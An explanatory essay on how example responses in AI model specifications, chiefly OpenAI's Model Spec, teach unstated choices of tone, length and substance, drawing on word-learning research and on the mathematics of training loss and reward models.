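# Example responses in AI model specifications: what they teach beyond the written rule

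## What an exemplar is and how it reaches a model

A model specification, or spec, is a document in which a developer states how its AI models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly, most recently in October 2026. Anthropic trains its Claude models against a document it calls a constitution. Developers around the world now publish such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one. Specs also have an official role in European regulation. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the EU's code for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions,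 the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, the standing text a developer places ahead of a conversation.

A principle is a rule or value stated in words. Many specs also contain exemplars, which are sample requests with sample replies, meant to show a principle applied. OpenAI's Spec usually gives two replies to the same request, one compliant and one in violation, a feature mentioned in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specs.

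### The tobacco company

In one exemplar from the October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for help writing a business plan to start a tobacco company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reprints this exemplar to show outsiders what exemplars look like. The compliant reply opens with the reasons the venture needs careful planning: heavy regulation, a competitive market and "unique challenges". It then introduces "a structured business plan to guide you" and ends in a bracketed ellipsis. The violating reply also opens with how complicated the venture is, but it puts ethical concerns ahead of the business model and begins a list of ethical questions. OpenAI's note on the fault reads "Emphasizes needing to ethically justify starting a tobacco company".

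The exemplar belongs to a section called "Assume best intentions", under which the model should read requests charitably, suppose that users want roughly what an average reasonable person wants, and avoid trivial clarifying questions. The model should refuse only when the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions prevail, requires it. The exemplar adds the case of a business that many people dislike. The model should help with it without first making the user defend the idea. This is the exemplar's illustrated point, meaning what its author wrote it to show.

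The compliant reply also reflects many other decisions. It opens with regulation instead of going straight to the plan. The portion OpenAI printed doesn't mention health harms, although a real plan for a cigarette company would have to address them, if only as a legal liability. The reply includes no questions about the country, product or budget, and it is a structured document.

The principle and the request account for some of this. The response is structured as a plan because the user asked for one. The advice against trivial questions partly explains why the response asks none, though the choice of country is hardly trivial for a business that depends on national tobacco law. The principle doesn't address the opening sentence. It arguably supports both mentioning health harms and omitting them. OpenAI wants the model to assume, absent other evidence, that users have a weak preference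 for kindness, truth and human flourishing, which someone could take as grounds for a sentence about disease. But OpenAI also warns against judging the user in the same section. The exemplar appears to support leaving disease out.

An open choice is a question about the reply that the principle leaves unanswered. An unstated choice is the answer an exemplar gives to that question, with no label or comment pointing it out. OpenAI's Spec gives an example of an open choice when it explains why it includes default instructions: a user asks for code, and the model could return a detailed explanation or just something that runs. OpenAI's remedy in such cases is to write a default. Nobody wrote a default for the opening sentence of a business plan, but the exemplar still supplies an answer.

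Many possible replies fall between the two tobacco replies, so the boundary is unclear even for the point they illustrate. Suppose a model delivers the whole plan and includes a paragraph on smoking-related disease under legal risk. It has not asked the user to justify anything, so it has not committed the named fault, but it has not matched the compliant reply either. OpenAI's own labels for the exemplar differ slightly in emphasis. The heading in the Spec is "Providing helpful context without imposing a subjective moral judgment", which makes the remark about regulation part of the lesson, as helpful context. The caption in the 2026 post ties the exemplar to intellectual freedom and to being non-judgmental, and on that description the remark is incidental.

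Because of the ellipsis, the exemplar doesn't show whether the plan should run to three hundred words or three thousand. Anyone who wants a complete reply to train on has to write the missing part, and so decides how long the plan is.

These details probably don't matter in a single exemplar, but they carry more weight when they repeat. Three exemplars in the October 2025 text deal with copyrighted material: a request for the full text of a book about four bunnies, a request for song lyrics, and a request to get past a newspaper's paywall. All three compliant replies begin with "Sorry" and end with a question. The relevant principle asks the model to respect creators' rights while striving to be helpful. That supports offering the user something else, but it does not obviously call for an apology or a closing question. Refusals elsewhere in the Spec vary more, so this pattern does not extend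 to the whole document.

An example can also make choices of substance that the written rule doesn't state. GovAI points out that the principle "Do not assist with the construction of CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) leaves it unclear whether a model may give general facts about such weapons, and suggests that examples can fill in the detail. In one example from OpenAI's Spec, a user asks whether a US programme that regulates dangerous pathogens covers the Ebola virus, and the compliant reply confirms in a single sentence that it does. The example shows that the model may give plain facts. The reply also contains no warning, and readers have to guess whether OpenAI meant to teach that too.

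An exemplar can settle more when the written text settles less. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the revision drops most of the style rules. That probably leaves more questions of style for exemplars to settle. Model updates also affect style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record separate updates in 2026 that trimmed needless caveats from one ChatGPT model and made another less prone to overly long or bullet-heavy replies.

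Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that many of the new edition's exemplars have "overdetermined answers" and fail to teach what the Spec wants in difficult cases. If he is right, the point such an exemplar illustrates adds almost nothing to the principle, and a model would learn mostly the manner of the response from it.

### Four routes into a model

An exemplar affects a model only if someone applies it, or something derived from it, to the model. OpenAI calls its Spec "an interface, not an implementation", avoids tying it to a training recipe, and acknowledges that no single method teaches all the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave a rough plan in which researchers and AI trainers would use the document as guidelines and the company would explore how far models could learn from it directly. Across the field, exemplars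 reach models by four main routes, which differ in how they affect the model.

The easiest route is the prompt. A developer places the exemplar in the text the model reads before the user's request, and the model tends to continue in the same manner because it works by continuing text. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change, so removing the exemplar from the prompt also removes its direct effect. An exemplar cut short with an ellipsis does limited harm here because the model can fill in the rest, though it may treat a two-sentence stub as a hint to be brief.

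Demonstration training, or supervised fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The training program takes a request and a sample reply and adjusts the weights to make each token of the reply (a word or piece of a word) more probable, given the tokens before it. This procedure does not distinguish the words that carry the point from the words around them. In the tobacco reply, training directly targets the remark about regulation but not the absence of a moral lecture, which has no words to reproduce. The model learns not to lecture only insofar as other openings become more likely and a lecture becomes less likely as a result.

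A preference pair consists of two replies to one request, one of them marked better. Training on pairs raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, either directly or through a reward model, which is a second model that learns to predict the preferred reply and then scores new ones. The model learns mostly from the differences between the two replies, including differences the author never thought about. The tobacco pair has fairly few unintended differences, because both replies open with a sentence on how demanding the venture is and differ mainly on the point being illustrated.

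Other pairs support more than one lesson. In an exemplar from OpenAI's 2024 announcement, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The better reply is a little over a hundred words long and gives a likely cause, some alternatives, a practical tip and advice on when to see a doctor. The worse reply is "You have orthostatic hypotension." OpenAI wrote the pair to show a model giving medical information without giving regulated medical advice, but it fits just as well with the lesson that long replies are better than short ones. One such pair would hardly teach a model that lesson, but thousands of pairs that favor the longer reply might.

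The last route goes through a grader, which is a person or a model that scores replies. The developer includes the exemplars in the grading instructions. The model in training writes its own replies, the grader scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent. The model does not need to see the exemplar, because it learns from the grader's scores, which depend on how the grader interprets the exemplar. For example, a grader who took the exemplar as a ban on demanding justification would pass the tobacco plan with a paragraph on disease, while a grader who took the compliant reply as a template might mark it down. The model would learn something different in each case. OpenAI's 2024 plan comes closest to this route because it was meant for trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments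 of replies supply the reward.

A developer can use several routes at once, so one exemplar may act on a model more than once and in different ways.

### Drafting models

OpenAI deliberately keeps the number of exemplars in its public Spec small. Training sets need far more, often thousands, because a model that has seen a principle applied to tobacco may not apply it to gambling or payday loans. People write exemplars slowly, and hiring those who know medicine or law well enough to write good ones costs money. Developers therefore use drafting models, which are language models that write exemplars, scenarios or grading notes from a principle.

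Usually, someone gives the drafting model the principle, perhaps with a few hand-written exemplars, and asks for a large batch of requests that would test it, including boundary cases, which lie close to the line between what a model should and should not do. The same model or another one writes replies, and people or other models discard the bad ones. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes a similar, partly automated process for testing, in which the company combined model generation with expert human review to create the prompts it used to measure adherence to the Spec.

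Every reply a model drafts has an opening sentence, a length and a level of caution. Where the principle gives no guidance on these, the model falls back on its own habits. The person who wrote the tobacco exemplar made a few unstated choices of this kind for one reply, while a model that extends the exemplar to ten thousand requests makes them in every reply, probably in much the same way.

Whether any of this matters depends on what models learn from exemplars, and on how anyone could tell. Models may learn choices that the written principle left open, or they may mostly learn the illustrated point. Reading the exemplars cannot settle either question. Learning more than the illustrated point would not have to be bad, since OpenAI wants its exemplars to convey tone as well, and tone is hard to put into rules. But a developer would presumably want to know which unstated choices its models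 had learned from the exemplars.

OpenAI's documents show why it is difficult to trace a model's habit to exemplars. Several compliant replies in the October 2025 Spec include offers that begin "If you want" or "If you'd like". In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", and the first phrase on its list was "If you want…". The exemplars may have helped to teach the habit. It may equally have come from raters who liked being offered more, or from earlier models whose drafts entered the training data, and the exemplars may merely reflect the same habit. Comparing the two documents is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

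## What developers say their examples are for

In its March 2026 account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI gives its exemplars two purposes. The main one is to show a difficult conflict and take a clear stance on it. "Secondarily", they should model the tone and style that OpenAI wants, because these can be "difficult to convey in prose".

### OpenAI's policy on examples

OpenAI classes both exemplars and decision rubrics as "interpretive aids". A rubric lists the considerations a model should weigh. Under the one on side effects, a model should limit irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises, while still getting the task done quickly and well. The rubric doesn't include weights for these considerations, so two careful readers could apply it to the same case and disagree. An exemplar gives the outcome for one case, and readers must work out the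 weights from it.

OpenAI picks the few exemplars it considers most informative, often hard requests near a decision boundary, and covers rarer situations with larger sets of tests. An exemplar doesn't have to simulate a full, realistic conversation, which is why the tobacco reply ends in an ellipsis. The reader has seen the distinction and a sample of the style before the reply breaks off.

This policy is the strongest case for letting examples teach more than their rule. If OpenAI tried to describe the tone of the tobacco reply, "be professional and encouraging" would fit, but it would also fit a reply that congratulates the founder on a bold idea. A ban on congratulations would still allow a reply written like a bank prospectus. The two printed sentences convey the tone faster than any list of such instructions, and a reader can guess from them how the same writer would answer someone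 opening a betting shop. If a developer insisted that examples teach only the written rule, its models would still pick up a tone from somewhere, but the developer would have given up its best way to show them the one it wants.

OpenAI makes a related argument about substance in the October 2025 Spec, where it calls its specific instructions "a template for handling conflicts", useful when the relative importance of two goals is hard to put into words. A template is meant to be reused on cases its author never listed, so OpenAI expects the model to carry over more than the text spells out on substance as well as tone.

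One of its drafting rules could limit what else an example teaches. Under this rule, authors should avoid "extraneous ambiguity or complexity" so that the core conflict and its intended resolution stay clear. This probably works for human readers, because the heading above an exemplar tells them what it is about. Training doesn't use that heading unless the developer supplies it, so a pair like the one about dizziness can be ambiguous as training data even if it is clear to a reader.

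OpenAI's description of its readers reflects the same split. In March 2026 it named people (its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers) as the Spec's primary audience. Yet the October 2025 edition described everything after the overview, except commentary, as direct instructions to the model. An author checking an exemplar for ambiguity must decide which of these readers it should be clear to, and the drafting rule doesn't specify which.

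The two jobs also call for different examples. Requests near a boundary help settle conflicts, while ordinary requests, such as an email to a landlord or a question about a spreadsheet, would better show how a model should normally sound. A model that learns its manner from boundary cases learns how to sound when it is refusing, qualifying, or explaining why it will help after all. It could, for example, start ending replies that aren't refusals with the closing question from the copyright refusals. OpenAI's ranking implies that when the two jobs conflict, developers should choose requests that clarify the boundary, and the model's manner has to come from the replies to those requests.

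OpenAI also wants the Spec to be legible, meaning that people can point to text when a model's behaviour surprises them. A habit that a model learned from exemplars meets this standard only partly, because a user could find replies that show the habit but no sentence that endorses it. It is also unclear whether the habit would count as a fault. OpenAI treats it as "a serious bug" when training teaches behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, but a habit that the written principle doesn't address does not contradict it.

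Somebody may still have approved the choice. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text, anyone there can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves each update. OpenAI reports that contributors can often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. That method suits conflicts between principles, but reviewers would not discuss the opening sentence of a business plan unless one of them thought to ask about it.

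### What the October 2026 revision changed

The five values of the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), which closely follows the company's announcement, style should now adapt to what people prefer instead of following detailed rules. OpenAI's changelog makes the same point, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report by the German technology site KIberblick.

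The Spec already had style guidance in February 2025. That edition had a section called "Be approachable", which OpenAI summarised as a default of "warm, empathetic, and helpful" conversation, and another on formatting and delivery called "Use appropriate style". By March 2026 the Spec also had principles named "Be warm" and "Be clear and direct".

Some of this material had become unnecessary before October. "Be clear and direct" had advised earlier models to show their work before answering problems that need calculation. In March, OpenAI observed that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. On August 18, 2026, it removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning (working through a problem before replying). Some of the differences between the October 2025 and October 2026 texts therefore come from earlier updates.

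OpenAI's two reasons for deleting guidance have different consequences for example responses. Deleting an instruction to show work doesn't affect a model that already does so. OpenAI argued in March that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics. But there is no objective criterion for how warm a reply should be or whether it needs bullet points. If OpenAI deletes a rule on warmth, a more intelligent model can't work out the answer by reasoning and has to get it from the user or from its training.

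Objectivity affects the wording of replies as much as their content, and it kept its stronger protection. Users and developers can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI thus lets the model infer from context that someone prefers short paragraphs, but not that they prefer agreement.

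Mowshowitz noted that the section on side effects, by contrast, dropped from root level, where no user or developer can override it, to user level, where explicit instructions can. OpenAI expanded the guidance at the same time, and a root-level rule now requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test.

The guidance on context expanded most visibly. In the October 2025 edition, a user's history was one of several cues that could override a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. The new edition has a separate section, "Consider context carefully". According to KIberblick, the model should not use information merely because it is available, or turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

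KIberblick also describes two of the section's examples. In one, an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying when a supplier's bank details have changed. In the other, a user told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The point of each is clear. Mowshowitz would probably call the pregnancy case overdetermined, as he did many of the new examples, and few people would defend the opposite answer.

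In each case, the principle leaves some choices open. When the agent stops a payment, it can mention possible fraud or just ask whether the new account is correct, and it can hold the whole batch of bills or only the doubtful one. After drafting the message to colleagues, the model can tell the user that it left out the pregnancy, or say nothing. The rules on context support either choice, since the model should not mention information merely because it has it, but users should never have to wonder whether personalisation made an answer worse. Any compliant reply that OpenAI prints or trains on has to make one choice or the other, and a model given many such replies could learn to always tell users what it has left out, or never to.

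### Whether exemplars now carry the style

In March, OpenAI argued that prose conveys tone badly and that exemplars can convey it. In October, it cut most of the Spec's style rules, so the sample replies now look like the main place where the Spec shows how a model should sound. Someone grading replies against the new edition will find fewer sentences about warmth and formatting, but every sample reply still has some degree of warmth and some format.

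OpenAI says the user's preferences now replace the written default, which could make the style of the example responses almost irrelevant once a user has revealed a preference. But many conversations open with one line from someone the model knows nothing about, and it still has to choose a length and a tone. In March, OpenAI described a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and the model still has to guess without a written default. The new rules on context may increase that need, because a user who asked for a short answer on Monday has not asked for short answers from then on.

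Examples in OpenAI's usual format are also poorly suited to teaching a model to adapt its style to the user. Each pair contains only one good reply, so it shows only one acceptable style. To show adaptation, an author would need the same request from two people with different tastes, and two compliant replies that differ in style but agree on substance. OpenAI has explained adaptation in prose instead. The October 2025 edition, for example, explains that a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. If the sample replies in a training set all share one style, they will tend to teach that style, even if the written guidance recommends adapting.

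In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, each instruction takes the authority level of the section that contains it, and OpenAI has described tone and style as guideline-level defaults that context can override. When a sample refusal in a section of hard rules includes an apology, the model must keep refusing however the user pleads, but it should drop the apology for a user who finds apologies grating. The sample doesn't show which part is a hard rule and which is adjustable, so a model trained on refusals that all apologise might learn the apology as firmly as the refusal.

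However, OpenAI also sets style in other ways. In January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the system prompt, and users can adjust warmth and emoji use in a settings menu. These controls act directly on the product, and OpenAI can change them without changing any exemplars. It has also been exploring new methods for training models on the five values, and it concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. The October deletions are therefore good evidence that the published document now relies more on exemplars to describe style, but weak evidence that exemplars have more influence on how ChatGPT sounds.

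The inference is stronger for developers who borrow the Spec. OpenAI has dedicated it to the public domain, and KIberblick recommends it as a template even for teams that use no OpenAI models. Such a team gets the principles and sample replies, but not OpenAI's system prompts or settings menu. If the team expands the sample replies into a training set, there are fewer other influences on the trained model's style, though the habits of the model that drafts the set are still one.

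### Which passages were style

Mowshowitz rejects the description of the passages OpenAI removed as style. They included passages on kindness, loving humanity and being curious, which he regards as values. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire", he wrote. He would have moved the passages to a higher level of authority, although he found the new Spec similar to the old one overall, in philosophy and in practice.

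OpenAI's own ranking gives Mowshowitz some support. He says "love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections at user level. OpenAI's March account put tone and style at guideline level, where context can change them. It reserved user level for defaults such as truthfulness, which it called anchors for trust and which only an explicit instruction can change. By that scheme, OpenAI had previously ranked love of humanity with truthfulness and above tone.

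In OpenAI's defence, much of the content may remain under other headings. The revised Spec lists care among its five values, and Newsroom America reports that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A model that does all this will often behave as a kind one would. But these are standards of conduct, which a competent solicitor could meet without warmth, and Mowshowitz wants the Spec to describe a disposition as well.

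Whether kindness is labelled a style or a value determines how much of an example reply the model should keep when the user changes. Suppose a manager who writes in clipped commands asks for a letter dismissing an employee. If kindness is a style, the model should match the manager's preference, and a cold letter is a good result. If it is a value, the model can be brisk with the manager but should still suggest a letter that treats the employee decently. The value of care probably favours the decent letter, since the employee is among those affected. A warm reply to a friendly user fits both readings. An example in which a curt user's preference conflicts with a vulnerable third party's interests would show far better which one is intended.

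### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on explaining the reasons for the behaviour it asks for. Mowshowitz sees a basic difference between OpenAI, which writes principles and rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the gap, if it changed it at all. A Chinese news report that drew on Reuters, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), instead presented the revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach. The two judgments concern different features, since arranging a spec under a handful of values brings OpenAI's document closer to Anthropic's in outline, while the instructions under those headings can remain rules. Constantin noted that Microsoft has had its own rulebook since September 2026, so developers now have several such documents to draw on.

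Reasons and examples leave different questions unanswered. Suppose a developer explained that its model should help the tobacco founder without a lecture because adults may run lawful businesses without justifying themselves to a machine. The model could then infer that a paragraph on disease in the legal risk section is acceptable, because it doesn't require the founder to justify anything. The tobacco pair alone doesn't settle this. But the reason wouldn't help the model decide whether the plan should be one page or ten, or whether to open with regulation or the market. Experiments can test how much explanations change what a model learns from its examples.

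A spec built on reasons still needs sample replies. For demonstration training, a person or a drafting model has to turn the explained values into text with a particular length and tone. A developer that publishes no examples would still make those choices, but in training data that the public can't inspect. The example pairs that OpenAI publishes at least let outsiders see some of the replies it considers good, including features it may not have meant to recommend.

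## Why a chosen example says more than its rule

Suppose a principle allows both long and short replies, but all three of its examples are short. Many readers would begin to suspect that the developer prefers short replies. Psychologists who study how people learn word meanings have a precise mathematical account of this inference, and the same math describes part of what happens when a developer trains a model on those three examples.

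### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagined a learner who hears an invented word, "fep", applied to a Dalmatian. The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, and dogs is a natural guess. The learner then hears it applied to three more Dalmatians. All three meanings still fit, but if "fep" meant dogs, it would be what Xu and Tenenbaum called a "suspicious coincidence" for four dogs picked at random all to be Dalmatians.

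They explained it with the size principle. If examples are random draws from the set that a rule allows, each member has a probability of 1/size, and n examples have a probability of (1/size)ⁿ. A narrow rule allows fewer examples, so it gives each one a higher probability, and this advantage multiplies with each new example that fits.

For example, a written rule might allow 100 kinds of reply, while a narrower, unwritten rule, "short and without caveats", allows only 10 of them. Before seeing any exemplars, the learner gives the narrow rule a 1% chance of being what the developer wants. A short, caveat-free exemplar has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the written one, so seeing it raises the odds on the narrow rule tenfold, from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. A second such exemplar raises them to 100:99, about 50%, and a third to 1000:99, about 91%.

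One exemplar that was long or contained caveats would undo this inference, because it has zero probability under the narrow rule. However, a long exemplar without caveats would refute only the rule that responses should be both short and free of caveats, and the learner could still suspect that the developer dislikes caveats. Similarly, the varied refusals elsewhere in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec count against a rule that every refusal should apologise, but not against the same rule limited to copyright refusals.

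The sizes and the 1% are invented, since nobody can count the kinds of reply a principle allows. The learner also needs some prior sense of which rules are plausible. Xu and Tenenbaum pointed out that if every conceivable set were equally plausible, the best rule would always contain only the examples seen. Readers of a spec consider a reply's length and caution because a developer might care about them, and ignore how often the letter "e" appears.

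In their experiment, 22 adults saw one or three labelled pictures and chose the other members of the category from 24 more pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose other kinds of dog (or the equivalent for vegetables and vehicles) 76% of the time. They did so 16% of the time after three nearly identical examples and 91% of the time after three varied ones, such as three breeds of dog. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the principle across a wide range of datasets.

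Lewis and Frank (2018) qualified this result in *Still Suspicious*. They ran 12 versions of the experiment with 600 participants in total. The narrowing was large when people saw single examples first, but it disappeared or reversed when they saw the sets of three first. Lewis and Frank suggested that participants still had the three examples in mind when they saw the single one. Someone who has just read three terse refusals might likewise interpret the next example differently because of them.

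Language models can show the effect too when the examples are in the prompt. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) used a game in which players infer a rule from a few numbers. The numbers up to 100 include 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two (counting 1), so seeing only 2 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1, while seeing 2, 16 and 4 favours it by about 360 to 1. The models became more sensitive to such coincidences when the prompt included knowledge that narrowed the candidate rules, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then matched people almost perfectly. By the same logic, a model might draw firmer conclusions about length from example responses if its prompt mentioned that length could matter, though the study did not test reply style.

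### How the examples were chosen

The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the replies the rule allows. Suppose instead that a contractor takes replies from an old chatbot's logs and keeps those that comply with the rule. If the old chatbot was always terse, the kept replies will be terse even if the rule also allows long ones. They all comply with both the narrow rule and the broad one, so the probability of the narrow rule stays at 1% however many examples there are. Psychologists call this weak sampling, as opposed to strong sampling, where the examples are drawn from the replies the rule allows.

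People take account of where examples come from, though less than early results suggested. In one experimental design, everyone ends up with the same three examples, but either a teacher or the learner picks them. Lewis and Frank repeated it five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016) and combined their results with those of the two original experiments. People generalised more narrowly when the teacher chose, with a standardised effect of 0.53, about a third of the original estimate.

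Many people also fall between the two assumptions. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee found that most participants behaved as if some of the examples were informative draws and the rest added nothing, though individuals differed widely. They give the example of a drinker whose first four beers are all Australian and all about 4.5% alcohol. The drinker shouldn't conclude that all beer is that strong, because the four are too closely related to count as independent observations. Exemplars by one author are related in the same way. A reader who treated three of them as a single draw would give the narrow rule a probability of 9% instead of 91%.

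### Examples chosen to teach

Neither assumption captures the fact that spec authors choose their examples deliberately. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models a teacher and a learner who each take the other into account. The teacher tends to choose examples that would lead the learner to the right rule. The probability that the teacher shows example d for rule h is proportional to P(learner believes h after seeing d)^α, where α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most convincing examples. The learner knows this and infers which rule would have led a helpful teacher to choose the example. The model alternates between the teacher's choices and the learner's inferences until both stop changing.

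This makes a run of similar examples even stronger evidence for the narrow rule. With α set to 1, one round of such reasoning raises the probability of the narrow rule from 91% to about 99% after three short examples without caveats, because a teacher who meant the wide rule would have known that three short replies were misleading and would have included a long one.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game about a hidden rectangle. Students acting as teachers mostly marked its corners, and when they marked points outside it, nearly all were close to the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points at the corners, but learners who picked the points themselves did not. OpenAI's violating replies work like the outside points, because a reply that only just breaks the principle helps the reader see where the limit is. But a rectangle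 has only four edges, while a violating reply can differ from the compliant one in tone, length and order as well as in the fault it illustrates.

Learners also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), gave preschool children a toy with four hidden functions. When an adult deliberately demonstrated one, the children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. They found 1.2 when the adult seemed to set off the function by accident, 1.3 when the adult broke off after demonstrating it, and 1.15 with no demonstration. A child who watches a complete lesson has reason to think the teacher has shown everything worth showing.

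The compliant reply in the tobacco example doesn't mention disease, but it ends in an ellipsis. Like the interrupted lesson, it is incomplete, so a careful reader can't tell whether the full plan would have covered health. Once a drafting model completes the reply without mentioning health, the omission looks deliberate.

People who write example responses also have to teach one part of a reply by showing a longer passage that contains it. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. Their 151 teachers made ten-bead necklaces, each meant to teach an apprentice three short patterns. The teachers chose simpler necklaces than chance would produce, which helped because simpler necklaces can be misread in fewer ways. In one illustration, a plain necklace fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and a busier one fits 46. Learners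 did better with necklaces made by people than with those generated by a model of teaching, possibly because people also expect learners to read from left to right.

OpenAI's advice to avoid extraneous complexity in exemplars makes sense for the same reason. But if every author simplifies, plainness becomes one more feature the exemplars share. A human reader can guess that the author simplified to teach the lesson and that a real business plan would be longer.

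These findings apply fairly directly to people who grade replies by a spec's exemplars, because they can make such guesses. Their guesses will often be right. OpenAI wants exemplars to convey tone, so a grader who notices that they are all calm and direct has probably learned something OpenAI meant to teach. But the same reasoning misleads graders when the exemplars share a feature only because of who happened to write them.

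### Learning from every word

Demonstration training arrives at something similar without any reasoning about teachers. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has one term for each word of the sample reply (strictly, each token), where p is the probability that the model gave that word:

loss = −log p(word 1) − log p(word 2) − … − log p(last word)

If 10 words of a 150-word reply illustrate the point, the other 140 also have terms in this sum. The marker that ends the reply usually has one too, so training directly teaches the model to stop at that length.

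A word that the model already expects adds little to the loss, so the 140 words don't necessarily have 14 times the influence of the 10. Suppose the point is new to the model, and it gives each of the 10 words a probability of 0.05 and each of the 140 a probability of 0.9. The 10 words then make up about two thirds of the loss. Now suppose the point is familiar but the manner is new, and the model gives each of the 10 words a probability of 0.9 and each of the 140 a probability of 0.5. The 10 words then make up about 1% of the loss, and nearly everything left to learn is manner. The exemplars with overdetermined answers that Mowshowitz complains about would have this second effect in training.

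The size principle also follows from this loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 kinds of reply has a loss of log 100, about 4.6, on each short, caveat-free exemplar. A model that spreads it evenly over only the 10 short, caveat-free kinds has a loss of log 10, about 2.3. Each such exemplar therefore favours the narrow model by about 2.3, the logarithm of the tenfold gain in the learner's odds.

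A model that writes replies can learn from this kind of coincidence because the probabilities it assigns to possible replies must add up to one. Any probability it keeps for long replies is unavailable for the short ones in its training set. This is consistent with Xu and Tenenbaum's argument that associative learners, which link features to words by how often the two occur together, learn nothing from the coincidence that all four "feps" were Dalmatians. Every "fep" was both a dog and a Dalmatian, so both features go with the word 100% of the time. Such a learner only has to decide whether something is a fep, and it can accept poodles as well without fitting the examples any worse.

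Even in people, the narrowing may not come from weighing one rule against another. *Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) describes a model that forms a tentative meaning from an object's properties and revises it only when a new example fits badly. The model reproduced the narrowing without ever comparing a full set of candidate meanings, and Caplan reports that it compared well with human behaviour in seven experimental conditions. So similar behaviour in a trained AI model is weak evidence that the model inferred what the developer wanted.

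### When two lessons fit the same pairs

In preference training, a common way to build a reward model is to give each reply a score r and set the probability that reply a beats reply b at

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the difference between the scores matters, so a feature the replies share, such as the similar openings of the two tobacco replies, cancels out. Training on the compliant reply as a demonstration would still teach that opening.

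A feature that always goes with the better reply doesn't cancel out when the two scores are compared. Suppose a reply's score is a simple sum in which following the principle adds A points and being short adds B, and the better reply in every pair both follows the principle and is shorter. The scores then always differ by A + B. If that total is 4, the model predicts the right winner 98% of the time, whether A is 4 and B is 0, A is 0 and B is 4, or each is 2. Adding more pairs of this kind, however many, would not distinguish these cases.

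These possibilities lead to different results when the model must choose between a long reply that follows the principle and a short one that breaks it. The difference in score is now A − B. The model picks the long reply 98% of the time if only the principle earned points, 50% if the principle and shortness earned equal points, and 2% if only shortness earned points. The training method determines which of these the model learns. If both weights start at zero and the two features are equally easy to detect, ordinary gradient training raises the weights equally, which gives the 50% case. If shortness registers twice as strongly inside the model as the principle does, the model picks the long reply only about 8% of the time.

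OpenAI's dizziness pair has the same structure, but with length reversed. Varied examples can separate the two lessons, and experiments show which features models learn.

### Where people and training part ways

In the calculations for both people and training, a run of similar examples favours a narrow rule, but the two treat the source of the examples differently. A person who learns that the short replies came from a terse old chatbot can disregard their length, whereas the standard loss has no term for the source. Shafto and colleagues made a similar criticism of neural-network models of learning, which specify how to update the weights but generally not where the data come from. A developer can describe the source in text accompanying each example, but the model has to learn how to use that description.

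Researchers have had to design programs specifically to use a teacher's intentions. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, by giving strings that did or did not match. The helpful examples came in clusters, whereas learning programs usually assume that examples are drawn independently. The researchers added reasoning about teaching to an existing program so that it could use the clusters.

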